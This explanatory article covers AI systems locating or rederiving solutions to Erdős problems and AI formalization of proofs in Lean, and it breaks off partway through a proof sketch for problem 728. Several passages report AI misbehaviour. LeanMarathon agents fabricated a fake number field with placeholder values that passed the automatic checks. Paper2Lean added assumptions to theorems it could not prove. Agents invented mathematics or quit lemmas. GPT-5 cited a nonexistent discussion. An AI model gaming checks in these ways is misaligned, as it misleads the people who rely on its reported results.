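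Bubeck's post of 12 October and Sellke's phrase "listed as open" were accurate. Weil's "previously unsolved" was false for all ten problems. "Open for decades" was also false, since Erdős and two colleagues published problem 1043 in 1958 and another mathematician solved it in 1961. Sawhney and Sellke gave their own account in November, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). For ten of the eleven other problems on which GPT-5 had made "progress", it had located partial results already in print. For the eleventh, problem 1041, it had helped to correct a misprint in the statement.

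GPT-5 did produce one new idea during the project, for problem 848, which was not among the ten. Sawhney and Sellke combined it with suggestions from three commenters on the website to solve the problem.

### From a screenshot to a paper of 2003

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to, or a screenshot of, the page for every open problem. They told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label, and to report significant partial progress if there was no solution. They ran many queries in parallel and had GPT-5 filter the answers. The references were generally accurate and easy to check by hand. GPT-5 never claimed to have found a correct reference when it had not, though it sometimes overstated a partial result. The website listed 685 open problems at the end of October, so the search found full solutions to roughly one problem in seventy.

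Problem 339 concerns any set A of whole numbers for which every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up at least some fixed positive share of all whole numbers, however far one counts. The squares are one such set, with r = 4, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Some numbers are sums of four different squares, such as 30 = 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, but 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 has to use the 1 three times.

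The source given for the problem is a 100-page work that Erdős and Ronald Graham published in 1980. It contains many other problems, and roughly 700 later works cite it, any of which could have contained the answer. The problem's number, 339, was no help in the search because it comes from Bloom's website and older papers don't use it.

*A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results* (Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, 2003) had already answered the question. Its title names Erdős and its abstract states the question, so it should have been one of the easier papers to find. But it uses the term "restricted addition" for sums of different numbers, and the citation database Scopus lists only eight works that cite it. People had discussed the problem on the website's forum without coming across the paper. GPT-5 Pro found it on the first query, from a screenshot. The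 website's entry, *Problem #339*, now credits Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne with answering yes to this question and a related one.

### Why the other solutions stayed hidden

The solution to problem 515 was harder to recognise, because it appears in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. Erdős had asked about a function f of a complex variable that is smooth everywhere and is not a polynomial. Is there always a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every positive λ? The 1984 paper studies integrals of e<sup>−F</sup> instead, where F belongs to a class called subharmonic functions. One such function is F = λ log |f|, and then

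e<sup>−F</sup> = e<sup>−λ log |f|</sup> = |f|<sup>−λ</sup>.

The paper therefore covers Erdős's integral, but a search for the words or formula in the question would be unlikely to find it. Sawhney and Sellke also had to check that the paper's definition allows F to fall to minus infinity, as log |f| does wherever f is 0. GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that made this clear. It later found a 256-page survey that states the connection on page 27.

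Problem 1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1, for a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. The problem asks whether every such region has a shadow of length at most 2 on some line. Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no by proving that one region has a shadow longer than 2.386 on every line. The result appears as a brief remark between two theorems, and even the standard reviewing journal's review of the paper overlooked it. Most of the proof is in a separate 1959 paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument.

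For problem 750, GPT-5 also had to add a step, an easy one that an ordinary search engine would not have supplied. The problem asks for a certain kind of infinite network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. For part of the problem, a 1982 paper gives a network with a slightly different property. From any m points, one can keep at least (1 − ε)m, where ε is a small number fixed beforehand, and split them into two groups with no links inside either. The larger group has at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is more than the (1/2 − ε)m that Erdős wanted.

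### Three later rediscoveries

After October, more people asked models to solve Erdős problems outright, and some of the resulting proofs turned out to be for problems that had already been solved.

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, worked through batches of problems with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and described it as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem". A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto admitted the mistake, the second of its kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

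Problem 333 is about how few numbers are needed to build a given set by adding pairs. The 19 numbers 0, 1, …, 9 and 10, 20, …, 90 produce every number from 0 to 99, since each is a multiple of ten plus a single digit. Similarly, about 2√N numbers are enough to build everything up to N. The question is whether far fewer than √N are always enough when the set is infinite but sparse, meaning that it takes up a vanishing share of the whole numbers.

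Theorem 2 of *Bases for Sets of Integers* (Erdős and Newman, 1977) shows that most sets of n numbers up to N require more than n/log N or √N/2 building numbers, whichever is smaller. When n = N<sup>0.6</sup>, the set is sparse, but √N/2 is the smaller figure for large N. Joining such sets at larger and larger values of N gives an infinite sparse set that cannot be built from far fewer than √N numbers, so the answer to Problem #333 is no. Erdős and Newman never wrote out this argument. They remarked only that infinite results generally follow from finite ones by "the familiar process of condensation". Erdős and Graham asked the question in 1980, and the website's entry, *Problem #333*, suggests that they had overlooked the theorem.

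The mathematicians who corrected Barreto knew about the 1977 paper because Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, had cited it earlier that month. Aletheia was working through 700 open problems for a survey, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). It also produced solutions to problems 397 and 1089 that turned out to be already known.

Problem 397 is about the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, written here as C(m). Erdős and Graham asked whether only finitely many products of different values of C can be equal. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many equal products. Its smallest case is

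C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

A reader can check this by hand. C(3) × C(4) is 20 × 70 = 1,400, and C(2) × C(6) is 6 × 924 = 5,544. C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544.

In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained the same family of examples with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalized the proof in Lean. The problem later turned out to be essentially one from China's 2012 selection test for its International Mathematical Olympiad team, and somebody had called it "too easy" on a forum for competition problems.

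Problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In a plane, the three corners of an equilateral triangle are all the same distance apart, but any four points give at least two distances. In d dimensions, d + 2 points are needed to guarantee two distances. Erdős asked whether, for fixed n, the required number divided by d<sup>n−1</sup> approaches a limit as d grows. It approaches 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Bannai and Bannai had given this result in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question.

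### Retrieval and rederivation

Retrieving a published proof shows that a model can search, while deriving the proof again without using the published one is evidence that it can do mathematics. Feng and colleagues tried to determine which Aletheia had done by reading its logs. They classed problem 333 as "literature identification" because Aletheia had cited the 1977 paper. They classed 397 and 1089 as "independent rediscovery" because they found no sign in the logs that Aletheia had taken its solutions from the earlier ones.

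The logs are not enough to settle the question, because a language model may have read the proof during training and be able to reproduce it without opening any document. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism" and consider problem 1089 a very likely case. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it referred many times to its 1983 sequel and took half of its own proof from there. Accounts also differ on who found the remark in the 1981 paper. Scientific American wrote that Google's model did, whereas Feng and colleagues say that their human experts did.

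Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, describe a clearer case in a chapter of the GPT-5 experiments. They asked the model for the smallest number of networks on the same n points such that every group of two or more points contains an odd number of links from at least one network. For three points, one triangle is enough, because each pair has one link and the whole group has three. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments and cited an online discussion that did not exist. It then gave an elegant, correct proof that at least n/2 networks, rounded down, are needed. Guruswami and Gopalan were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When asked in a fresh session, "Do you know anything about the following question?", GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

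Rederivation is easier to establish when the published proof is newer than the model's training data. In August 2025 Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a standard way of minimising a function by moving downhill in repeated steps. It proved that the method has a certain property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. A revised version, which Bubeck did not give the model, raised the limit to 1.75/L. In about 18 minutes and without web search, GPT-5 Pro proved the property for step sizes up to 1.5/L, using a different proof. A model copying the revised paper would presumably have given 1.75/L. Most solutions to Erdős problems are decades old, so this kind of test is rarely possible for them.

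### An inflated claim and a faster search

Some critics dismissed the October result entirely. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". That is unfair, because the model had supplied the references and Weil had presented the answers as new. Weil's claim did deserve criticism. Solving ten problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades would have been a major advance in AI, and most people who read the post had no way of knowing that "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

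A search like the one for problem 339 can save mathematicians from working on a problem that has already been solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before finding that a 1976 paper, unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it.

The website's records also suggest that AI had a large effect. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved" between October 2025 and early February 2026, mostly by finding old papers. That is about 25 a month, compared with between five and six a month for Bloom's 111 changes of status between January 2024 and August 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's effect, because the site had a new comment section and much more publicity by then, and some of the 100 involved new proofs. Nobody has measured how many hours the searches saved.

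The saving also matters less for mathematics than the number of problems suggests. Feng and colleagues think AI solutions to Erdős problems often repeat old work because the solutions are too simple to attract attention when people find them. They suspect that mathematicians also found many of the remaining, apparently new solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing. Finding such a solution lets the website be corrected and saves the next person some effort, but seldom affects other research.

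### Why checking the proof does not help

Checking that a proof is correct does not show whether the result is new. Lean accepted the solution to problem 397, and eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* contrasted this verified and supposedly original proof with the embarrassment of October. The verification was sound, but it could not reveal that the result dated back to a 2012 selection test.

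Problem 707, about sets of numbers whose differences are all distinct, is an even clearer example. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) gives a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture and reports that Marshall Hall had published a different one three decades before Erdős posed the problem. To be safe, the mathematicians had ChatGPT write proofs of both in Lean, which can check that each counterexample works but not that Hall's came first.

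Checking whether a solution is new requires a literature search, and here the generator–verifier gap applies in only one direction. Establishing that a problem has already been solved may take years, but anyone who has the right paper can confirm it quickly. No such paper can confirm that a problem is still unsolved, and each failed search only makes it more likely. Feng and colleagues found that the longest part of their project was checking whether solutions were already in print and whether they answered the question Erdős had meant. The number they considered new and autonomous fell from nine to five as they checked, and Quanta Magazine later put it at four.

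Bloom, Tao and others have begun to post unsuccessful AI searches on the website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print, but it can be wrong. The organisers of First Proof tested their first set of problems on language models in early 2026 to make sure that no answers were available. Soon after they released the problems, a partial proof of one turned up in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had contributed the problem.

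## Gauss and the formalization of known proofs

Formalizing a published proof raises no question about whether the theorem is new. Besides confirming the proof, the work can produce definitions and lemmas that other mathematicians can use. Until 2025, formalizing a serious theorem took people months or years. By late 2026, AI systems could formalize some whole research papers in a day or two, but mathematicians disagree about how much of the resulting code is worth keeping.

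### From a printed proof to Lean

A formalization usually starts from a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language. The blueprint splits the proof into lemmas small enough to tackle one at a time and records how they depend on one another. Someone then writes the definitions and the statement of each lemma in Lean, with `sorry` in place of every proof. Lean accepts `sorry` with a warning, so the whole structure can compile before anyone has proved a single lemma. People or AI systems then replace the placeholders with proofs, beginning with the lemmas that depend on nothing unproved.

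Some of these proofs fail. If the step is too large, the lemma needs splitting into smaller ones. If the statement is wrong, somebody has to correct it and revisit every later lemma that relies on it. Once the main theorem has a complete proof, the more general parts can go into Mathlib, whose maintainers review every addition.

The sphere packing problem, which is to find how densely equal spheres can fill a space, shows how the text grows. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe a packing in words as a set X of centres and a separation r > 0 such that ‖x − y‖ ≥ r for all x and y in X. Their Lean version, slightly shortened and with comments added, is:

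```
structure SpherePacking (d : ℕ) where
  -- a set of points in d-dimensional space
  centers : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))
  -- a real number
  separation : ℝ
  -- a proof that this number is positive
  separation_pos : 0 < separation
  -- different centres are at least that far apart
  centers_dist : Pairwise (separation ≤ dist · · : centers → centers → Prop)
```

Taken literally, the sentence in words rules out every packing that contains a sphere, because x and y could be the same point, at distance 0. Readers assume that x and y are different, but the Lean code has to state this, which it does with `Pairwise`. The spheres need another definition, and density needs two more, one for the share of a large ball that the packing fills and one for the limit of that share as the ball grows. With these definitions, the main theorem fits on one line: `SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`.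 It means that in eight dimensions no packing is denser than E8, a particular regular arrangement that fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

Proofs grow even more than statements when they are formalized. The published proof integrates functions along paths in the complex plane without specifying the paths, since any reasonable choice gives the same answer. Mathlib had that fact only for rectangles, so the team had to choose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another formalization, in which a step described in the source paper as a routine calculation became about 14 lemmas, and the words "an induction gives" became 22 items.

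### How long people took

The best-known human project is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem by him and Dustin Clausen. Unlike most formalizations, this one was meant to find out whether the proof was right. Johan Commelin led the work, which ended on 14 July 2022, a little over 19 months after Scholze's request. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) lists at least 20 people who took part.

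Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao began a project to formalize the prime number theorem in January 2024, and it took about 18 months. According to the Simons Foundation, its volunteers included software engineers with a few free hours at weekends. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* that even this project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

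These figures are elapsed times. They are a poor guide to the hours of labour, because many contributors had other work and some were learning Lean as they went.

### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

In September 2025 the startup Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and the strong form puts a tighter limit on the error. The formalization took about three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code, with some 1,100 theorems and definitions.

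People did much of the planning. Poiroux (2025) explained in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* that people wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. Gauss wrote four of the main files. Three others came from Kontorovich and Tao's project, with some statements changed and the proofs repaired to match. When Gauss got stuck, a mathematician rewrote the passage or broke it into smaller steps. Adam Topaz, a mathematician in the discussion, remarked that most of the blueprint's lemmas were steps that an ordinary proof would leave implicit.

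People also checked the most important formal statements, because Gauss sometimes misstated a lemma and occasionally went on to use it. Jason Rute, another participant, gave the toy example of a proof that needs the fact that 1/2 < 1. An agent might write exactly that in Lean, which by default treats these as natural numbers and rounds 1/2 down to 0. The resulting lemma is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't help later, when the proof needs the fraction.

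Gauss took three weeks and the volunteers took 18 months, but this 26-fold difference isn't a usable measure of speedup. The two projects proved different versions of the theorem, Gauss had the earlier project's files to adapt, and the volunteers had been learning Lean in their spare time. Rute also pointed out that experienced people had formalized the prime number theorem before, probably in less time.

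### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions in 2016 and later won a Fields Medal. In February 2024 she began formalizing the proof with Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate who wanted to learn the mathematics from her. Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined them. By January 2026 they had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including all the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. They still lacked several hard proofs, including those of two identities that required moving an integral along an awkwardly shaped path.

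In late 2025 an earlier version of Gauss filled 30 of the placeholders in the Sphere Packing Project. The maintainers recount on the project's blog that Math, Inc. then stopped writing to them. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan for coffee and said that Gauss had finished dimension 8. Gauss had worked from the team's blueprint and code and taken five days. The project had grown to 80,000 lines, which a later clean-up reduced to 60,000.

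The team then checked that Gauss had changed none of their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They looked for tricks that might have made Lean accept an invalid proof, and David Renshaw, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, ran the code through a separate checking program. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely the 60,000 lines followed the proof in their blueprint.

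A speedup makes more sense here, because the estimate is for the same theorem from the same starting point. The team thought that finishing dimension 8 would have taken six more months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Six months is about 180 days and Gauss took about five, so it was roughly 36 times as fast. The six months is a guess that assumes the tools the team already had, which included other AI systems. That work would also have produced code the team wanted to keep, while the factor of 36 covers only getting a proof that Lean accepts.

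Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, starting from the published paper alone. Scientific American puts the result at around 120,000 lines. The 24-dimensional work is better evidence that Gauss could work without a human plan, although the paper uses similar techniques to the eight-dimensional proof that Gauss had just completed. Nobody had estimated how long people would take to formalize the 24-dimensional proof, so the speedup can't be calculated.

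Math, Inc.'s secrecy upset the team. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. later told Scientific American that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences. The team's aims also differed from the company's. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team had taken up the project to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work. Hariharan and colleagues write that Gauss's more direct approach did not fully serve those aims.

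### From AlphaProof to agents for whole papers

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, was the first of these systems to attract wide attention. In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, equivalent to a silver medal. *From Solvers to Research* notes that experts had translated the problems into formal language by hand, so AlphaProof only had to prove statements that others had formalized. By 2026, AlphaProof was part of a larger Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, and Harmonic's Aristotle could turn a new prose proof into Lean.

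Formalizing a whole paper is difficult in a different way because it may need hundreds of definitions and lemmas that fit together, and changing one can break others far away. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues built LeanMarathon, which assigns separate duties to several copies of GPT-5.5. One agent reads the paper and writes a blueprint as a single Lean file, with each lemma's prose version beside its formal statement. Another compares the main theorems with the intended ones but cannot edit the file, which prevents it from resolving its own objections. Proving starts only when this reviewer has no more objections.

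Many agents then work in parallel on lemmas whose prerequisites are ready. Before attempting a proof, each agent looks for mistakes in its lemma and tries to refute it with simple cases. It may add small lemmas but may not change the formal statement it has to prove. If the statement looks wrong, the agent reports the problem to a repair agent, which has the original paper. A fixed program checks every change before it enters the shared file.

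Zhang and colleagues tested LeanMarathon in three runs on two papers about Erdős problems. Each run started from the paper and formal or informal versions of the target theorems, with no further help.

| Target | Lines of Lean | Hours of agent work, longest chain | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four theorems on irrational sums, including problem 1051 | 8,513 | 11.6 | $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 3,988 | 11.5 | $189 |
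| Problems 164 and 1217 (lines include the code for 1196) | 14,592 | 40.7 | $624 |

All seven theorems now have complete proofs. The total cost was $1,070 for 258 lemmas and theorems, or about $4 each. The hours exclude time spent waiting for the automatic checks, and the run on irrational sums took about three days from start to finish. Aristotle was given the same two papers. After 40 hours, its formalization of one still had two gaps, and after 24 hours it had not proved the target theorem of the other.

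The runs also caught errors. In Lean, an infinite sum that doesn't converge counts as 0, so the first formal version of problem 1196 held even for divergent sums. An agent noticed this, and the repair agent added the missing condition. The proof in the paper on irrational sums had a gap. It assumed that every term aₙ in a certain block was at least eⁿ, but the argument guaranteed this only for the block's last term, and the term before it could be smaller. The repair agent weakened one lemma to allow for that case, and the theorem still held.

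An earlier version of LeanMarathon had spent about twelve days on the same paper without proving any of the main theorems. Its repair agent had no access to the paper and responded to difficulties by inventing mathematics that was not in it. Its proving agents could give up on a lemma by saying the proof would be too long, and often did.

LeanMarathon also failed on OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about unit distances. The disproof depends on advanced number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents made up an empty object, labelled it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. This code compiled and passed the automatic checks, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run stalled only because later steps needed properties that the fake object did not have.

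With stronger models, the organisation of the work matters less. In *LeanFlow* (2026), Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues gave two papers to two language models. Kimi-K2.6 finished within 2,000 calls using the full workflow, but ran out of calls without the queue that assigns tasks. GPT-5.5 finished with every version of the workflow. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor report that the special tools they had needed in February and March had become largely unnecessary. They give a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages whose prerequisites are all in Mathlib.

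### Costs and failures in late 2026

In October 2026, Scott Armstrong's *Autoformalization is now very easy* listed several results that Armstrong and collaborators had formalized in the previous two or three weeks. A famous theorem on the equations of fluid flow took roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines, and Armstrong's 145-page paper with Vicol took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. Six months earlier, Armstrong had not expected to be formalizing new research papers by the end of the year.

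The largest formalization of a known proof so far is that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude agents wrote a complete proof in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of all the statements and their dependencies. Humans guided them only with occasional remarks about which part to do next, but Anthropic's walk-through of the proof also credits 106 files to earlier human projects, including Buzzard's. The result goes further than Buzzard's grant had promised, since it assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Comparing the 11 days with the five years of Buzzard's project would be misleading, because his project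 was also meant to produce a library.

Failure rates depend on what counts as failure. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic system on 20 papers about mathematical optimization, and every resulting project compiled with no placeholders left. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers. They judged 21 of 494 items (about 4%) unfaithful, spread over seven papers. In the worst paper, a quarter of the items were unfaithful. This is partly because the system may add an assumption to a theorem after repeatedly failing to prove it. In one case it assumed key facts that the paper proves.

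The agent in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalized the main theorems of seven papers, but for five of them it openly took well-known outside results as axioms. Missing background material is the most common obstacle. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources and found that success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. Bai and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by first formalizing part of a textbook on their subject.

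Formalizing each paper in Bai and colleagues' test took between 11 million and 275 million tokens, most of them presumably from rereading the same files. The papers were between 5 and 43 pages long. Ilin and Nugent (2026), who had a $200 subscription, estimate in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* that formalizing one theorem from a graduate textbook would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, including about $10,000 for rereading.

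### Code that others cannot build on

Ilin and Nugent wanted to assess the quality of AI-written proof code, using Grothendieck's vanishing theorem from algebraic geometry. They wrote the formal statement themselves and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. In nine days of work, it produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. Nugent, an expert in Lean, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a submission to Mathlib.

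Nugent found that only one of the agent's 62 definitions was done properly. Some were pointless, such as a new name for the condition that one number is less than another. Others were too narrow. The agent defined one construction only for the kind of object in this proof, although the same idea applies much more widely. Anyone who needs the general version must write it and then prove that the two agree, which can be more work than starting again. Some lemmas were also too narrow. Where a person would prove that x = y, the agent sometimes proved only that if x = 0 then y = 0, because the rest of the argument needed no more.

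Claude and OpenAI's Codex then spent about two weeks responding to the review. They reorganised the files and generalised the lemmas Nugent had listed, but failed to find other lemmas with the same fault. The definitions did not noticeably improve. The proof had taken nine days to reach, and after three weeks of review and repair it was still not suitable for Mathlib.

Hariharan and colleagues found similar faults in Gauss's code. Gauss repeated arguments instead of turning them into lemmas, wrote single proofs hundreds of lines long, and proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. They remark that producing the 80,000 lines was easier than cutting them to 60,000.

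In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) looked for such differences across whole libraries. They compared three libraries that people review, including Mathlib, with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review. In the AI-written libraries, a typical theorem's proof contained 0.81 to 3.22 smaller facts proved inside it, where no other proof can use them, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-reviewed libraries. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37% of their theorems and definitions as private, which means that other files cannot refer to them, compared with at most 4% in the human-reviewed libraries.

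Part of this difference comes from the purpose of the code. Mathlib keeps an archive of one-off proofs, written and reviewed by its community, which contain 0.89 such facts per theorem, about as many as the better AI-written libraries. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison covers few libraries and doesn't adjust for their subjects or ages, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI.

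### Is one-off code good enough?

In October 2026 seven leading figures from the Lean community responded to calls to formalize all of mathematics as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. They consider a poor formalization worse than none. In *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso (2026) summarises their advice for deficient AI-written code as throwing it away and rewriting it properly, with plenty of help from AI.

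Liehr and colleagues reply that most mathematicians want to know whether their own papers are correct and have no plans to contribute to Mathlib. For that purpose, ugly code is as good as elegant code, provided somebody has read the main statement and the definitions it uses. Mitchell Taylor, one of the guide's three authors, makes the same case from experience in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). This argument answers the objection for an individual paper, but a library that other people will use still needs good definitions.

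A more ambitious reply is that AI will use the code even if people don't want to. Buzzard, who had doubted in 2025 that such systems could handle definitions well, said of the Fermat proof that AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". The best evidence is the proof itself, because its later parts rest on thousands of theorems that other agents had written. Ilin and Nugent also allow that too many narrow lemmas may do little harm in a large collection that agents search. People would still find such a collection hard to use as a reference.

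AI can also do some of the cleaning. Gauss reduced its sphere packing code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), AI is good at local tasks with easily checked results, such as shortening a proof or extracting a reusable lemma, but still noticeably weaker at choosing definitions for a library. Choosing definitions requires judgement about everything that people may later want to build on them. This distinction fits Ilin and Nugent's experience.

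Some people formalize in order to learn, and cleaner code would not satisfy them. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio argues that mathematicians understand a subject better by formalizing it, and that their code records that understanding. Hariharan had started the sphere packing project for much the same reason.

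### Upkeep

Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and code that compiles with one version may fail with the next. The day after Math, Inc. announced its formalization of the prime number theorem, Kim Morrison, one of the seven who later wrote the October appeal, asked how easily Gauss could update the code. One file already had an error under newer versions. Morrison considered such repairs essential for AI-written projects to be part of the wider Lean library system. When Asher and Pellegrino compiled a collection of 44 AI-written libraries a year later, ten did not build completely, although only 32 of 3,273 files were missing.

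A mathematician who only wants to check one paper can avoid maintaining the code by storing the right versions of Lean and Mathlib with it, but combining two projects requires bringing both to the same version. Long proofs and duplicated lemmas make that harder, and Hariharan and colleagues were removing both from the Gauss code before merging it into their own.

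## Erdős problem 728 and AI proofs with no known precedent

On 4 January 2026, ten days after the false alarm over problem 333, Kevin Barreto announced that AI had solved another Erdős problem, number 728, a fairly technical question about factorials. This time nobody found an earlier solution. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the argument, and Aristotle translated it into Lean.

### What Erdős was asking

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus. It builds on the older result that if a! × b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n. Problem 728 loosens the condition, so that a! × b! only has to divide n! × k!, where k = a + b − n is the excess. The question is how large k can then be.

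For example, 7! × 4! = 120,960 does not divide 8! = 40,320 because it is larger. The excess is k = 7 + 4 − 8 = 3, and 8! × 3! = 241,920 is twice 120,960.

Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, then k = b and both products equal n! × b!, so the divisibility holds for every b and k can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably meant to exclude this case. People on Bloom's website worked out a version in the intended spirit, in which a and b both stay well below n and k is comparable to log n. The formal statement on Google DeepMind's page *Erdős Problem 728* requires k to lie between two chosen multiples of log n. According to a note there, the version then on Bloom's website was trivial because it set no upper limit.

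### From 4 to 6 January

In earlier attempts, Barreto and Liam Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine, they learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was.

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument for problem 728, and Barreto passed it to Aristotle. An employee of Harmonic, the startup that makes Aristotle, wrote in the discussion thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI* that Aristotle has a good chance of translating an English proof into Lean if the proof is correct. A successful translation therefore also tests the original argument.

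Lean accepted the proof, but the statement proved was only one reading of a vague question. The website's users discussed which reading Erdős had meant and agreed to count the result as partial. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. It said yes and gave a new argument, which Aristotle turned into a formal proof the next day. The theorem is that for any positive numbers c₁ < c₂ and any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many solutions with k between c₁ log n and c₂ log n, and with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n.

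The proof at first existed only in Lean, where it was hard to follow. Boris Alexeev, another user of the site, ran Aristotle on its own proof and got a simpler one. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to rewrite that proof in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote much of the text and that he checked everything by hand to the standard of a journal submission. Tao found the ability to write and rewrite an exposition quickly more interesting than the solution. Even so, the version with the full literature review is dated 27 January, three weeks after the formal proof.

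### How the proof works

The proof looks only at cases where n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. Write C(r, s) for the number of ways to choose s things from r. The condition on factorials then becomes

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

In the example above, m = 4 and k = 3, and C(7, 3) = 35 divides C(8, 4) = 70.

One number divides another if every prime p appears at least as often in the prime factorization of the second as in that of the first. Kummer's classical theorem gives this count for C(2m, m) as the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. In base 5, for example, 4 + 4 is written 13, with one carry, and C(8, 4) = 70 is divisible by 5 exactly once. The count for C(m + k, k) is at most the largest number of times p divides any one of m + 1, …, m + k. To show that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), it is therefore enough to find an m whose doubling produces at least that many carries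 for every prime.

For primes larger than 2k, this happens automatically. The reason is easier to see in base 10, although 10 is not prime. If m + 3 = 4,000, then m = 3,997. Its last three digits are all 5 or more, so doubling m produces three carries, one for each zero in 4,000. In general, a number slightly below a multiple of a high power of p ends in a run of large digits.

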